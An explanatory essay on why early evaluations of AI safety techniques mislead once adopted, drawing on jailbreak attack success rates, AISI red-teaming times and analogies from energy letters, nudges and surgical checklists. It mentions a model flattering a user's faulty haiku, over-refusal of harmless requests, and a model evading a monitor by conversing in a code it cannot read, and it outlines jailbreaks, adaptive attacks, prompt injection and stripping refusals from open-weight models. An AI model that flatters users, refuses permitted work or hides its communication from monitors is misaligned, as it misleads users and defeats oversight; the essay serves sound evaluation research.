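# Why early evaluations of AI safety techniques can mislead once the techniques are widely adopted

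## What an early evaluation measures and what adoption changes

An early evaluation of an AI safety technique is the first published measurement of how much the technique helps, made when adoption (the share of relevant systems or organisations that use it) is close to zero. The technique's inventors usually run the evaluation themselves, on a few models, against the attacks known at the time. If the result is good, other developers take up the technique, customers and regulators start to expect it, and people keep citing the first figure as evidence that it works. By then, different staff are running the technique on different systems, and attackers have a reason to study it. The first figure may still hold, but it may also be far too high, or too low, even if the original experiment contained no mistakes.

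### Four techniques and what they are meant to achieve

Red teaming is testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. A red team might look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it or set it up to withhold. A universal jailbreak, which works across many different harmful requests, is more serious. Red teaming protects people only if developers repair the flaws it finds, so evaluators count the flaws, or compare how often attacks succeed before and after the repairs. Both measures depend on who does the testing and how. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, notes that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all affect what the team finds. It also warns against treating a lack of findings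 as a sign of low risk, since teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. In the common version, a second model first learns to predict the ratings, because training requires more answers than people could rate by hand. The benefit is that the model behaves better than it did before, for example by giving more helpful answers or fewer false ones. Evaluators usually measure how often fresh raters prefer the new answers to the old, and also test the model for truthfulness and harmfulness. But a high rating is only a stand-in for a good answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

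Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs them with refusals and trains the model on the pairs. Many developers also use adversarial training, in which they build attacks on their own model and train it to refuse them. The benefit is the drop in the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure, so a proper evaluation also has to count over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. This requires a second list of prompts, containing innocent questions that look a little like dangerous ones.

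A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful content. A developer can retrain it after a new attack without changing the main model. Its benefit is the harmful exchanges it stops that would otherwise have gone through, which evaluators measure by running the same attacks with the classifier on and off. It also requires extra computing and blocks some harmless traffic by mistake. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Refusal training and classifiers both offer much less protection on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, because a user can retrain the model to comply or run it without the classifier.

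### What goes into an attack success rate

For most of these techniques the headline figure is an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The two shares can differ widely, because a request can count as a success if any one of many attempts on it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an experiment on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, in which one attack method scored 89 percent and another 31 percent. The higher-scoring method generated 392 answers per harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The other method generated only one answer per request. If a request has a 1 percent chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent.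 Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a smaller Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers very random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 percent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, using a slightly different judge.

So the rate depends partly on the test. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, in general, the number depends on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, and that changing any of the last four changes the number even when the model stays the same.

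A static test uses a fixed list of attacks that people wrote before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker has changed in response to a particular defence. Defences that pass static tests often do much worse against adaptive attacks. Inventors tend to start with static tests because they take little effort to run and other researchers can repeat them.

External validity is how well a result found in one setting holds in others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the usual social science definition, which asks whether a cause still has its effect when the people, settings, treatment or outcomes vary, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a further difficulty for chat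 systems. An evaluator can write down a probability distribution over everything users might type, but doing so gives no reason to expect that users will follow it. What they type next depends on their own choices, the model's last reply, the interface and the job they are doing.

Testing more prompts from the same source does not show how a model will respond to prompts from another source. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1 percent of prompts has less than a 5 percent chance of giving none in a test of 299 prompts. A test with no harmful answers is therefore decent evidence that the true rate for prompts of the same kind is below 1 percent. Ten thousand more prompts from that source would only make the estimate more precise.

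### The benefit as a function of four things

It helps to write the benefit down as a function:

b(x, q, a, s) = u(x, a, s) − d(x, q, a, s)

Here u is the attack success rate without the technique and d is the rate with it, so b is the number of percentage points by which the technique lowers the rate. (For RLHF, the rate of bad answers can replace the attack success rate.) The variable x is the adopter, with its particular systems and users; q is the skill of the people who implement the technique; a is the attacker's strategy; and s is the adoption share.

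Each of the four can change the result. For x, Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that was rare in the model's training data, so a technique that tested well in English may work less well for a company whose customers write in Swahili. Skill covers everything an adopter does to the system around the technique, including changes it makes for other reasons. The same review describes a study in which language models that developers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models, so an adopter who relied on the benchmarks would not have noticed the increase in errors.

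An attacker can change strategy without any new idea, just by trying more times. If each try has an independent 5 percent chance of success, ten tries have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one success. The adoption share is the least obvious of the four, because it concerns what other organisations do. An attacker has little reason to spend a week breaking a defence that protects one product, but much more reason when the same defence protects a hundred, because one working attack then works on all of them. Wide use can also change how careful people are and which other protections they keep.

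An early evaluation reports an average of b, and so does a later one, but they are averages over different things:

B(early) = average of b over early adopters, skilled practitioners and old attacks, with s near 0

B(later) = average of b over everyone who uses the technique by then, with the skill they have and the attacks they face, at the current s

With random assignment, a large sample and a reliable judge, an evaluator can estimate the first average, B(early), as precisely as they like. It is an error to use that result as an estimate of B(later), because two things have changed by then. The mix of adopters, practitioners and attacks is different, and s has risen. Because the benefit itself depends on s, even the original adopter, with its original staff, may get a different benefit from the one it had in the trial. The four variables are also not independent, since early adopters often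 employ the most skilled people and attackers respond to s. The places that test or adopt a measure first may also differ from later ones in how much it helps them, which leads to an error known as site selection bias.

### From 75 points to 25

An example with invented figures shows how the losses add up. Suppose attacks succeed on 80 percent of harmful requests when a system has no defence. The inventors of a safeguard classifier install it, and in their trial the rate falls to 5 percent, a benefit of 75 percentage points.

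As the classifier spreads, half of all traffic comes to pass through systems whose operators have set it up less well. Attacks succeed 30 percent of the time on those systems and 5 percent of the time on the rest, so the average rate is 17.5 percent and the benefit is 62.5 points. Attackers then adapt, and their success rate rises to 70 percent against the weaker implementers and 40 percent against the skilled ones. The average becomes 55 percent, which leaves a benefit of 25 points, a third of the benefit measured in the trial.

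| Situation | Rate, skilled implementers | Rate, weaker implementers | Average rate | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 5% | none yet | 5% | 75 |
| Weaker implementers serve half of traffic | 5% | 30% | 17.5% | 62.5 |
| Attackers have also adapted | 40% | 70% | 55% | 25 |
| Attackers adapt, skilled implementers only | 40% | none yet | 40% | 40 |

The share of the 50-point loss attributed to each cause depends on the order of the steps. Putting weaker implementation first, as above, attributes 12.5 points to it and 37.5 to the attackers. If attackers instead adapt while only skilled implementers use the classifier, the benefit falls from 75 to 40 points, a loss of 35. When weaker implementers then take over half the traffic, it falls from 40 to 25, a loss of 15.

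How much each cause accounts for depends on which one the analyst counts first, because the causes interact. Before the attackers adapt, the weaker implementers' rate is 25 points worse than the skilled ones'; afterwards it is 30 points worse. Giving the weaker implementers half the traffic worsens the overall rate by half of that gap, which is 12.5 points before the adaptation and 15 after it. The difference is small here, but with other numbers it can change which cause looks larger. Suppose the weaker implementers' rate had been 70 percent before the adaptation and 75 percent after it. If the analyst counts weak implementation first, it accounts for 32.5 points and the attackers for 20, but if the analyst counts the attackers first, they account for 35 points and weak implementation for 17.5.

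Averaging the two orders in the original example attributes 13.75 points of the loss to implementation and 36.25 to the attackers, but this split is only a convention. Someone deciding what to fund is better off asking how much each remedy would recover from the present state. If every implementer became skilled today, the benefit would rise from 25 to 40 points. If a new version of the classifier returned the attackers to their old success rates, the benefit would rise from 25 to 62.5. These gains add up to 52.5 points, more than the 50 that were lost, which is another sign that no single correct division exists.

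### When the early figure is too low

An early evaluation can also understate a technique's benefit if it uses a poor judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked. If the judge catches a fraction t of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction f of the harmless ones, a true success rate α will be measured on average as tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two systems with the same true rate of 50 percent can be measured at 60 and 46 percent, even when the judge is 80 percent accurate on both. It follows that if t and f are the same with and without a safety technique, the technique's measured benefit is (t − f) times its true benefit. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.3, a true benefit of 75 points would be measured as 45.

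Practitioners also get better at using a technique, and later versions fix faults in the first. New attacks may also raise the undefended rate. If that rate had risen from 80 to 95 percent in the invented example, the final benefit would have been 40 points instead of 25, even though just as many attacks would have gotten through the defense.

The closest thing to real evidence of improvement comes from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI system reads are meant to make it act against its user. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report, uses the term more loosely for inputs that get round safeguards. It plots the attack success rates that developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fall slightly over time, although attackers with ten tries still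 succeeded about half the time. The fall is somewhat encouraging, but the newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, so nobody can credit it to one technique. Each figure also dates from shortly after the model's release, so the trend is a series of early evaluations and does not show how well any one defence holds up over the months in which attackers get to know it.

### How uncertain the later benefit is

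The International AI Safety Report is cautious in both documents about whether safeguards work. Bengio writes in the foreword to the November 2025 update that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and that their effectiveness varies across time and applications. Bengio and colleagues attribute the uncertainty partly to developers building and releasing models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. They add that developers often apply safeguards inconsistently, and that the field lacks shared metrics for tracking how well a safeguard performs over time.

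The 2026 edition, published in February, takes the same view. Bengio and colleagues describe technical safeguards as improving but unable to prevent harmful behaviour reliably in all contexts, and they list the limited evidence on how safeguards perform across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. They call for more research on how robust safeguards are for different users, including small and medium-sized companies, which in the notation above is a question about x and q. They add that an effective safeguard does not ensure safety on its own, because adoption and implementation vary between developers. They also give an example of how attackers respond when s is already high. Developers use adversarial training on almost all leading models, and attackers keep finding new attacks that work.

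These are judgements from a review of other people's research, and neither document estimates how much any technique's benefit has changed since its first evaluation. The data for such an estimate mostly do not exist. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries. It covered 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a voluntary international scheme, and few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world.

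## The first adopters and test sites are not typical

Few AI safety techniques have gone through the same careful trial at dozens of organisations, so it is hard to check whether the first organisations to try one were unusual. Economists could check this for a letter about household electricity use, and found that it reduced use noticeably more in the first places to send it than in later ones.

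### 111 trials of one letter

Opower, an American company, posts Home Energy Reports to households on behalf of their electricity utilities. Each report is a two-page letter with tips for using less electricity and a bar graph comparing the household's use with that of its 100 nearest neighbours in similar-sized houses. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) collected the results of 111 trials at 58 utilities, which randomly assigned 8.6 million households, about one in twelve in the United States, to receive the letters or not. It measured the benefit as the percentage by which the letters reduced electricity use over the first year.

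Every one of these trials was sound. The average site had about 77,000 households, the letters were much the same everywhere, only about 0.6 percent of recipients cancelled them in the first year, and most people did not know they were part of a study. The randomisation was also useful, because when Allcott estimated the effect at the first ten sites without the control groups, for example by comparing the same homes before and after the letters began, the results differed substantially from the randomised ones. So running the individual trials better would not have prevented the error Allcott later found.

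Allcott used detailed records on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101. The conditions for a forecast were good, because the ten sites were spread around the country and the records included things that could plausibly affect savings, such as house size and type of heating. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7 percent at the first ten sites, but by 1.26 percent at the later 101. Two standard ways of adjusting for differences between households gave forecasts that were too high by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or about one third and one half of the actual saving. In a national programme, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

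The adjustment that produced the larger error moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Homes with electric heating respond more to the letters and were about three times as common at the later sites, so the method predicted bigger savings there, but the savings were smaller. When Allcott made a separate prediction for each later site, the predictions did not correlate with the actual results.

The decline also continued after the first ten sites. Sites that started a year later saved 0.17 points less on average, and the 46 that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05 percent. Going back in time, the academic experiment that first demonstrated the idea had an effect three to six times as large as those at the first ten Opower sites. In that experiment, researchers hung the neighbour comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. (Delivery by hand may account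 for some of the difference.)

This was partly because of which utilities signed up. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to buy the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown good results and states had tightened their energy-saving rules. Once they joined, their customers saved less energy, perhaps because they paid less attention to what the company sent them.

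Another cause was the order in which utilities enrolled households. Many began with households that used a lot of electricity, which have more to cut, and extended the programme to other customers if it went well. On average, a utility's next site saved 0.09 percentage points less than its previous one, and much of that drop disappears once Allcott accounts for how much electricity the households used. Utilities chose these households deliberately and sensibly, but the selection between utilities was mostly accidental, since Opower's president told Allcott that at the start neither the company nor the utilities it served had much idea how the effects would vary.

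Allcott found that the known characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in savings between earlier and later sites. An evaluator who had corrected for wealth, politics and ownership in advance would therefore still have forecast too high. Even the full set of 111 sites is unrepresentative of the country. Applying their average saving to all large American utilities gives an estimated saving of $1.80 billion in the first year, but adjusting for how the other utilities differ lowers the estimate to $1.45 billion.

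In the function b(x, q, a, s), this was mostly a change in x, the adopter. The letters barely changed, and nobody was trying to defeat them. An AI safety technique faces the same problem with its adopters, and attackers also try to defeat it.

### Schools where the first sites did worse

Education research suggests that early sites do not always do better than later ones, which is a reason not to discount every early result by a fixed fraction. Evaluators of school programmes usually recruit districts purposively, meaning that they choose them for practical reasons, such as size or willingness to take part, instead of at random. In *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly*, Bell, Olsen and colleagues (2016) asked what would have happened if evaluators had tested Reading First, an American federal reading programme, only in districts of that kind.

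An earlier conference version, *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012), describes the method. The researchers had Reading First data for every school district in 15 states, and used it to estimate the programme's effect on pupils' achievement across all those districts. They then estimated the effect using only the districts that had volunteered for some other education study. The difference between the two estimates is the error an evaluator would have made by using only the volunteers.

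In the 2016 version, which used the districts from 11 such studies, the estimate was 0.10 standard deviations too low on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely results are spread, and education researchers use it to compare effects across different tests.) Bell and colleagues consider this a substantial error by several benchmarks. The result concerns a single programme, so it does not show that school trials generally understate benefits, but it does rule out the idea that early sites always overstate them.

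What matters is whether the places that take part early are also the places where the measure works best. Olsen (2022), in *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies*, states the condition: the estimate is biased when a site's probability of inclusion is correlated with the effect there. If p is each site's probability of taking part early and b is its benefit, then with a large number of sites:

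average b at early sites − average b at all sites = Cov(p, b) / average p

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when high values of p tend to go with high values of b, and negative when they tend to go with low ones. Suppose a safeguard would bring half of all companies a benefit of 60 percentage points and the other half 40, so that the true average is 50. If 30 percent of the first half and 10 percent of the second volunteer for early trials, the average among volunteers is 55. If the volunteering rates are reversed, it is 45. Adding more volunteers makes the estimate more precise but does not move it to 50, which would require choosing sites differently.

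In the Opower case, wealth and environmentalism raised both p and b. In education trials, recruiters prefer districts that can supply many pupils, and Olsen notes that participating districts tend to be much larger, more urban and more disadvantaged than average. A recruiter can have good reasons to approach such a district without any idea how well its pupils will respond.

Early evaluations of an AI safety technique could overstate or understate how much it would help later adopters. A company that volunteers to try a new safeguard classifier may have more capable staff than most, which would make the early figure too high. But Allcott points out that organisations willing to try something new may already have other effective programmes in the same area, so each addition helps them less. Similarly, a developer that already blocks most attacks may gain little from a filter that could greatly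 help a developer with no defences.

### How much of a striking result is luck

Early results can also be too high when the test sites are perfectly typical, because people mostly hear about the striking ones. Suppose researchers test many techniques. The true benefits vary around a mean m with a standard deviation of τ, and each test adds random error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow a bell curve and a test shows a benefit of y, the expected true benefit is:

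m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (y − m)

This is called the shrinkage formula because it pulls each result towards the mean. Suppose the mean benefit is 10 percentage points, the spread is 10, the error is 10, and one technique scores 40. The fraction in brackets is 100/200, or one half, so the expected true benefit is 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 points. The technique is probably a good one, but half of its lead over the average is probably luck. A second test of the same technique, on the same model and against the same attacks, would show about 25 on average. Someone who saw the result fall from 40 to 25 might wrongly conclude that attackers had adapted.

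Noisier tests call for more shrinkage. In the example, the expected true benefit is 34 points if the error is 5 instead of 10, but only 16 if the error is 20. Inventors can also create the problem within one project by trying several versions of a technique and publishing the one that scores best. If ten versions all have a true benefit of 10 points and each test has an independent error of 10, the highest score will be about 25 on average.

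Research on nudges shows how large the effect can be. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a simpler form or a reminder letter, that leaves people's options and financial incentives essentially unchanged. Many governments have nudge units, teams that apply such ideas to public services. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

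The government figure is unusually informative because the two units recorded every trial they ran, whatever the result, while journals have no such record. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in the working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale*, found over four times as many published studies just above the usual threshold for statistical significance as just below it. They estimated that trials with no significant result had about a 10 percent chance of being published.

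The journal trials were also much smaller, with a median of 484 people in each treatment group compared with 10,006 in the government trials, and small trials make selection worse. The median journal trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points. By the standard formula, its estimate would have to be about 4.4 points or more to count as significant. If a nudge's true effect were 1.4 points, a trial of that size could produce a significant positive result only by overstating the effect at least threefold.

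The share of the gap that comes from selective publication is less certain. DellaVigna and Linos concluded in the working paper that selective publication could explain the whole gap, but they lowered the estimate to about 70 percent in the published version. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the journal studies more often involved contact in person, while the government units relied more on letters and emails. Because the two sets contained different nudges, the comparison cannot show how far any single nudge fell short of its first result.

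People who knew the published research overestimated the average effect of nudges in the government trials. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to guess it, the median guess was 4 percentage points. People who ran nudges for a living came much closer, with a median guess of 1.95.

School programmes show a similar decline. Tanner's *External Validity in U.S. Education Research* uses a federal database of education studies to follow programmes that were tested more than once. Compared with the first trial, the average effect was 0.097 standard deviations smaller in the second and 0.121 smaller in the third. These are large falls, given that the average effect across the whole database was 0.24. The median falls were about half as large, so a few steep drops pull up the averages, and Tanner found no clear pattern from the fourth trial on. Possible explanations include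 luck in the first trial, difficulties in expanding a programme, and improvements in what the control group receives.

Tanner's and Bell's results, both about American schools, suggest opposite biases in early estimates. The districts that take part in trials seem to respond less than average, which would make early estimates too low, yet first results still tend to be higher than later ones. Both can be true, because the first effect depends on where trials take place and the second on which programmes look good enough to try again.

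Applying the shrinkage formula to AI safety techniques requires knowing m and τ, which depend on all the results, including those that inventors never wrote up. Without a register like the nudge units', we can only guess both values.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. In part of this work, its experts look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI measures how many hours of expert work the jailbreak takes.

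AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Experts broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public, but they needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second. Both attacks concerned biological misuse and, once found, worked about equally well. AISI credits progress of this kind to extra layers of safeguards, including additional training and real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and repair universal jailbreaks quickly.

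That is a real improvement, and it is about fortyfold. But it is a comparison of two models in one of the domains that developers defend most heavily. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented it as what happened "between model generations", which makes it sound like a change across the industry. (The release did add that protection varies between companies and that every tested system remained vulnerable.)

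AISI stresses how uneven the progress is. Xander Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, gave approximate times for some other comparisons in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies calls the time taken a rough metric, and the figures depend on the skill of one team.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
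| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harms) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

These figures can support very different conclusions about the same period. Compared with the older model, which took 10 minutes to break, the successor that took 7 hours shows a fortyfold improvement, while the recent model that took 30 minutes shows a threefold one. Someone who tried a non-biological request on a well-defended recent model could get a harmful answer after 10 minutes and conclude that nothing had changed, though this comparison is loose because the older model's time was for biological requests. AISI likewise writes that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse someone measures.

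This unevenness can arise because a company builds a monitoring model to catch only one kind of misuse. AISI suggests that some kinds of misuse are also easier to defend against because few harmless requests resemble them, so a strict filter affects fewer legitimate users. If developers start with those, they are doing roughly what the utilities did when they began with heavy users of electricity. The first results then come from the places where the technique is most useful or easiest to apply. Extending it to computer crime or fraud, where harmful and harmless requests look more alike, may bring a smaller benefit and affect more legitimate users.

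### Capability is a poor guide to robustness

These differences will not necessarily fade as models improve, even though a more capable model should be better at recognising a harmful request. AISI tested models with attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. It compared the models' robustness to these attacks with their scores on GPQA, a benchmark of general capability, and found an R² of 0.097. This means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness between models. The correlation is about 0.3, so more capable models did do slightly better, as Davies also says, but an evaluator could not confidently predict a model's robustness from its capability.

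Greater capability can even help an attacker. AISI gives the example of a model conversing in a language or code that the weaker monitoring model cannot understand. According to AISI, the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into building and testing them. Early evaluation results may therefore not hold for later adopters, since investment is likely to be one of the main differences between developers that pioneer a safeguard and those that add it later because their customers expect one.

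The companies whose models AISI tests may also be unusual. AISI works with leading developers to attack and improve their safeguards, much as Opower began with the utilities that were willing to talk to it. Developers that refuse such tests, or that no institute has approached, are probably either better or worse defended than these companies. The tests also differ from everyday use because AISI sometimes works with a version of a model that has different safeguards from the public one.

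### Open-weight models

Progress has been slowest for open-weight models, whose users can strip out the safeguards. AISI reports that removing trained refusals is cheap, and that developers cannot fix weaknesses after release because they no longer control the copies. In its tests, AISI broke the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the less well defended closed models. Early evidence suggests that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but AISI considers it unclear how precise or effective this is in practice.

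Open-weight models matter for any estimate of B(later), the average benefit after a technique has spread, because they are not far behind closed models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap in general capability at four to eight months. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber security as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap in cyber security had been six to ten months.

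A dangerous skill that takes 7 hours of expert work to extract from one company's model may be available within a year from a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. Averaged over every system with that skill, the benefit of the first company's safeguards then falls, even though they work as well as before. AISI still sees value in safeguards, because strong defences on the most capable and widely used models delay the point at which a dangerous skill becomes widespread and easy to obtain, and governments and others can use the delay to prepare.

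### Differences between models in late 2026

The unevenness persisted in 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a public contest, held from 16 to 27 November, in which people tried to break 24 models. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4 percent. If every attempt on a model had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra and about six for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Any average for "current models" would therefore depend heavily on which of the 24 were included. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, had reported a similar divide among four leading models: two withstood attack, and the other two were broken for under $300 each.

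The gaps are smaller between the newest models from the largest companies. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks that seek help with biological weapons, a single attempt had a 2.9 percent chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 percent chance of breaking Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. On the chemical version, the chances were 1.4 and 5.7 percent. Even between these models, the ratio depends on the domain, rising from about twofold on the biological version to about fourfold on the chemical one.

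Versions of a model that share a name can have different safeguards, and so give different test results. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. An early version without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests from a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Testing only the full product would not have revealed that, for a time, its classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals on that test.

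A model's behaviour can also change after the launch-day test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tested models from ten developers on the same biology prompts between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 percent of the harmless prompts to about 57 percent. An over-refusal rate measured for that model in October would have been out of date within weeks.

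## The same technique in less practised hands

People who invent a safety technique know why each step is there and usually make time for every step when they test it. Organisations that adopt it later work from a written procedure and assign it to staff who have other work to do. These staff may hurry or skip steps that seem pointless, and if a manager wants proof that they followed the procedure, they may record every step as complete when they did only part of the work. In the function b(x, q, a, s), the skill q then falls as the adoption share s rises.

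Some of the best evidence on this comes from surgery, where researchers have measured the effect of one safety checklist in a small trial and across whole health systems, and have watched what surgical teams do with it.

### From eight hospitals to 101

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through at three points in an operation. Some are simple checks, such as confirming the patient's identity, while others require the team to discuss something, such as how much blood the patient might lose. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share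 of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

Hospitals took up the checklist quickly. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide used the checklist or expressed interest in it, according to *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014). But the 2009 study had no control group, and its rates imply only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. Five of the eight hospitals showed no significant improvement, as Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) point out in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

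Urbach's team studied what happened when nearly every hospital in Ontario adopted a checklist. The provincial government had decided to publish how often each hospital used one, starting in July 2010, and all 101 hospitals in the study introduced theirs between June 2008 and September 2010. The researchers compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced its checklist.

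The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, after adjustment for differences between the patients. The odds of dying were 9 percent lower after the introduction (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). These data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds to a 3 percent rise, but not with the near-halving in the 2009 death rates, which correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.53. Complications barely changed, going from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

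Ontario's patients may have had less to gain from the checklist. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Ontario's results before the checklist were already comparable to those that earlier studies found after it was introduced. But for deaths, this is largely because 61 percent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, which very few patients die from. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate started at 1.71 percent, slightly higher than in the 2009 study, and fell only to 1.58 percent.

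### Ticking the boxes

Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, thought the checklist probably failed in Ontario because "it was not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. Ontario's hospitals had reported using it in 92 percent of operations in the spring of 2010, and in at least 98 percent from then on. Leape did not believe such figures. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he wrote that if a checklist is compulsory, whoever keeps the records will make sure every box is ticked.

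Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between recorded and actual use of the checklist. In Colorado, more than 90 percent of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's version. Biffl and colleagues then had staff at ten hospitals watch 854 operations without telling the surgical teams. The table gives the share of operations in which the team covered each of several items due just before the first cut.

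| Item | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| Correct patient and procedure | 95–99% |
| Correct site on the body | 91% |
| Everyone stops other activity | 77% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 39% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 30% |
| Expected blood loss | 19% |
| Expected length of the operation | 16% |

The teams kept the identity checks and mostly dropped the conversation. Some of this was reasonable, since people who work together every day do not need to introduce themselves. But Haynes and the surgeon Atul Gawande say they designed the checklist to strengthen communication, and hospitals already required many of the other checks before it existed. A team that keeps only those checks will get little benefit from the checklist, even if it truthfully reports using it every time.

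Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024) show in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* how a false record can arise without anyone intending to deceive. They observed 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019. A nurse had to confirm on an electronic form that the team had completed the checklist, including a debriefing at the end. Nurses often ticked all the boxes before the surgeon had made the first cut, so the form recorded debriefings as complete even though they rarely took place.

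The hospital had a target of 100 percent complete records. If a nurse left a box empty, the system sent an error report, sometimes weeks later, to whoever had finished the record, even if that nurse had not been in the room. The form allowed "no" as an answer, but most nurses did not see it as a real option, and they could not make a surgeon hold a debriefing. Ticking early avoided this trouble and kept the hospital's reported compliance high. This was one hospital, years after the Ontario study, so it does not prove that the 2010 figures were false, but it makes Leape's suspicion easier to believe.

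### Too little time, or too little help

Leape also doubted that any benefit would appear within three months. Two leaders of the Toronto part of the 2009 study made a similar objection in a reply published by Longwoods. But Urbach's later period ran from the fourth to the sixth month after each hospital started, and longer or shorter periods gave similar results. Even so, figures from Scotland suggest that the objection is partly right.

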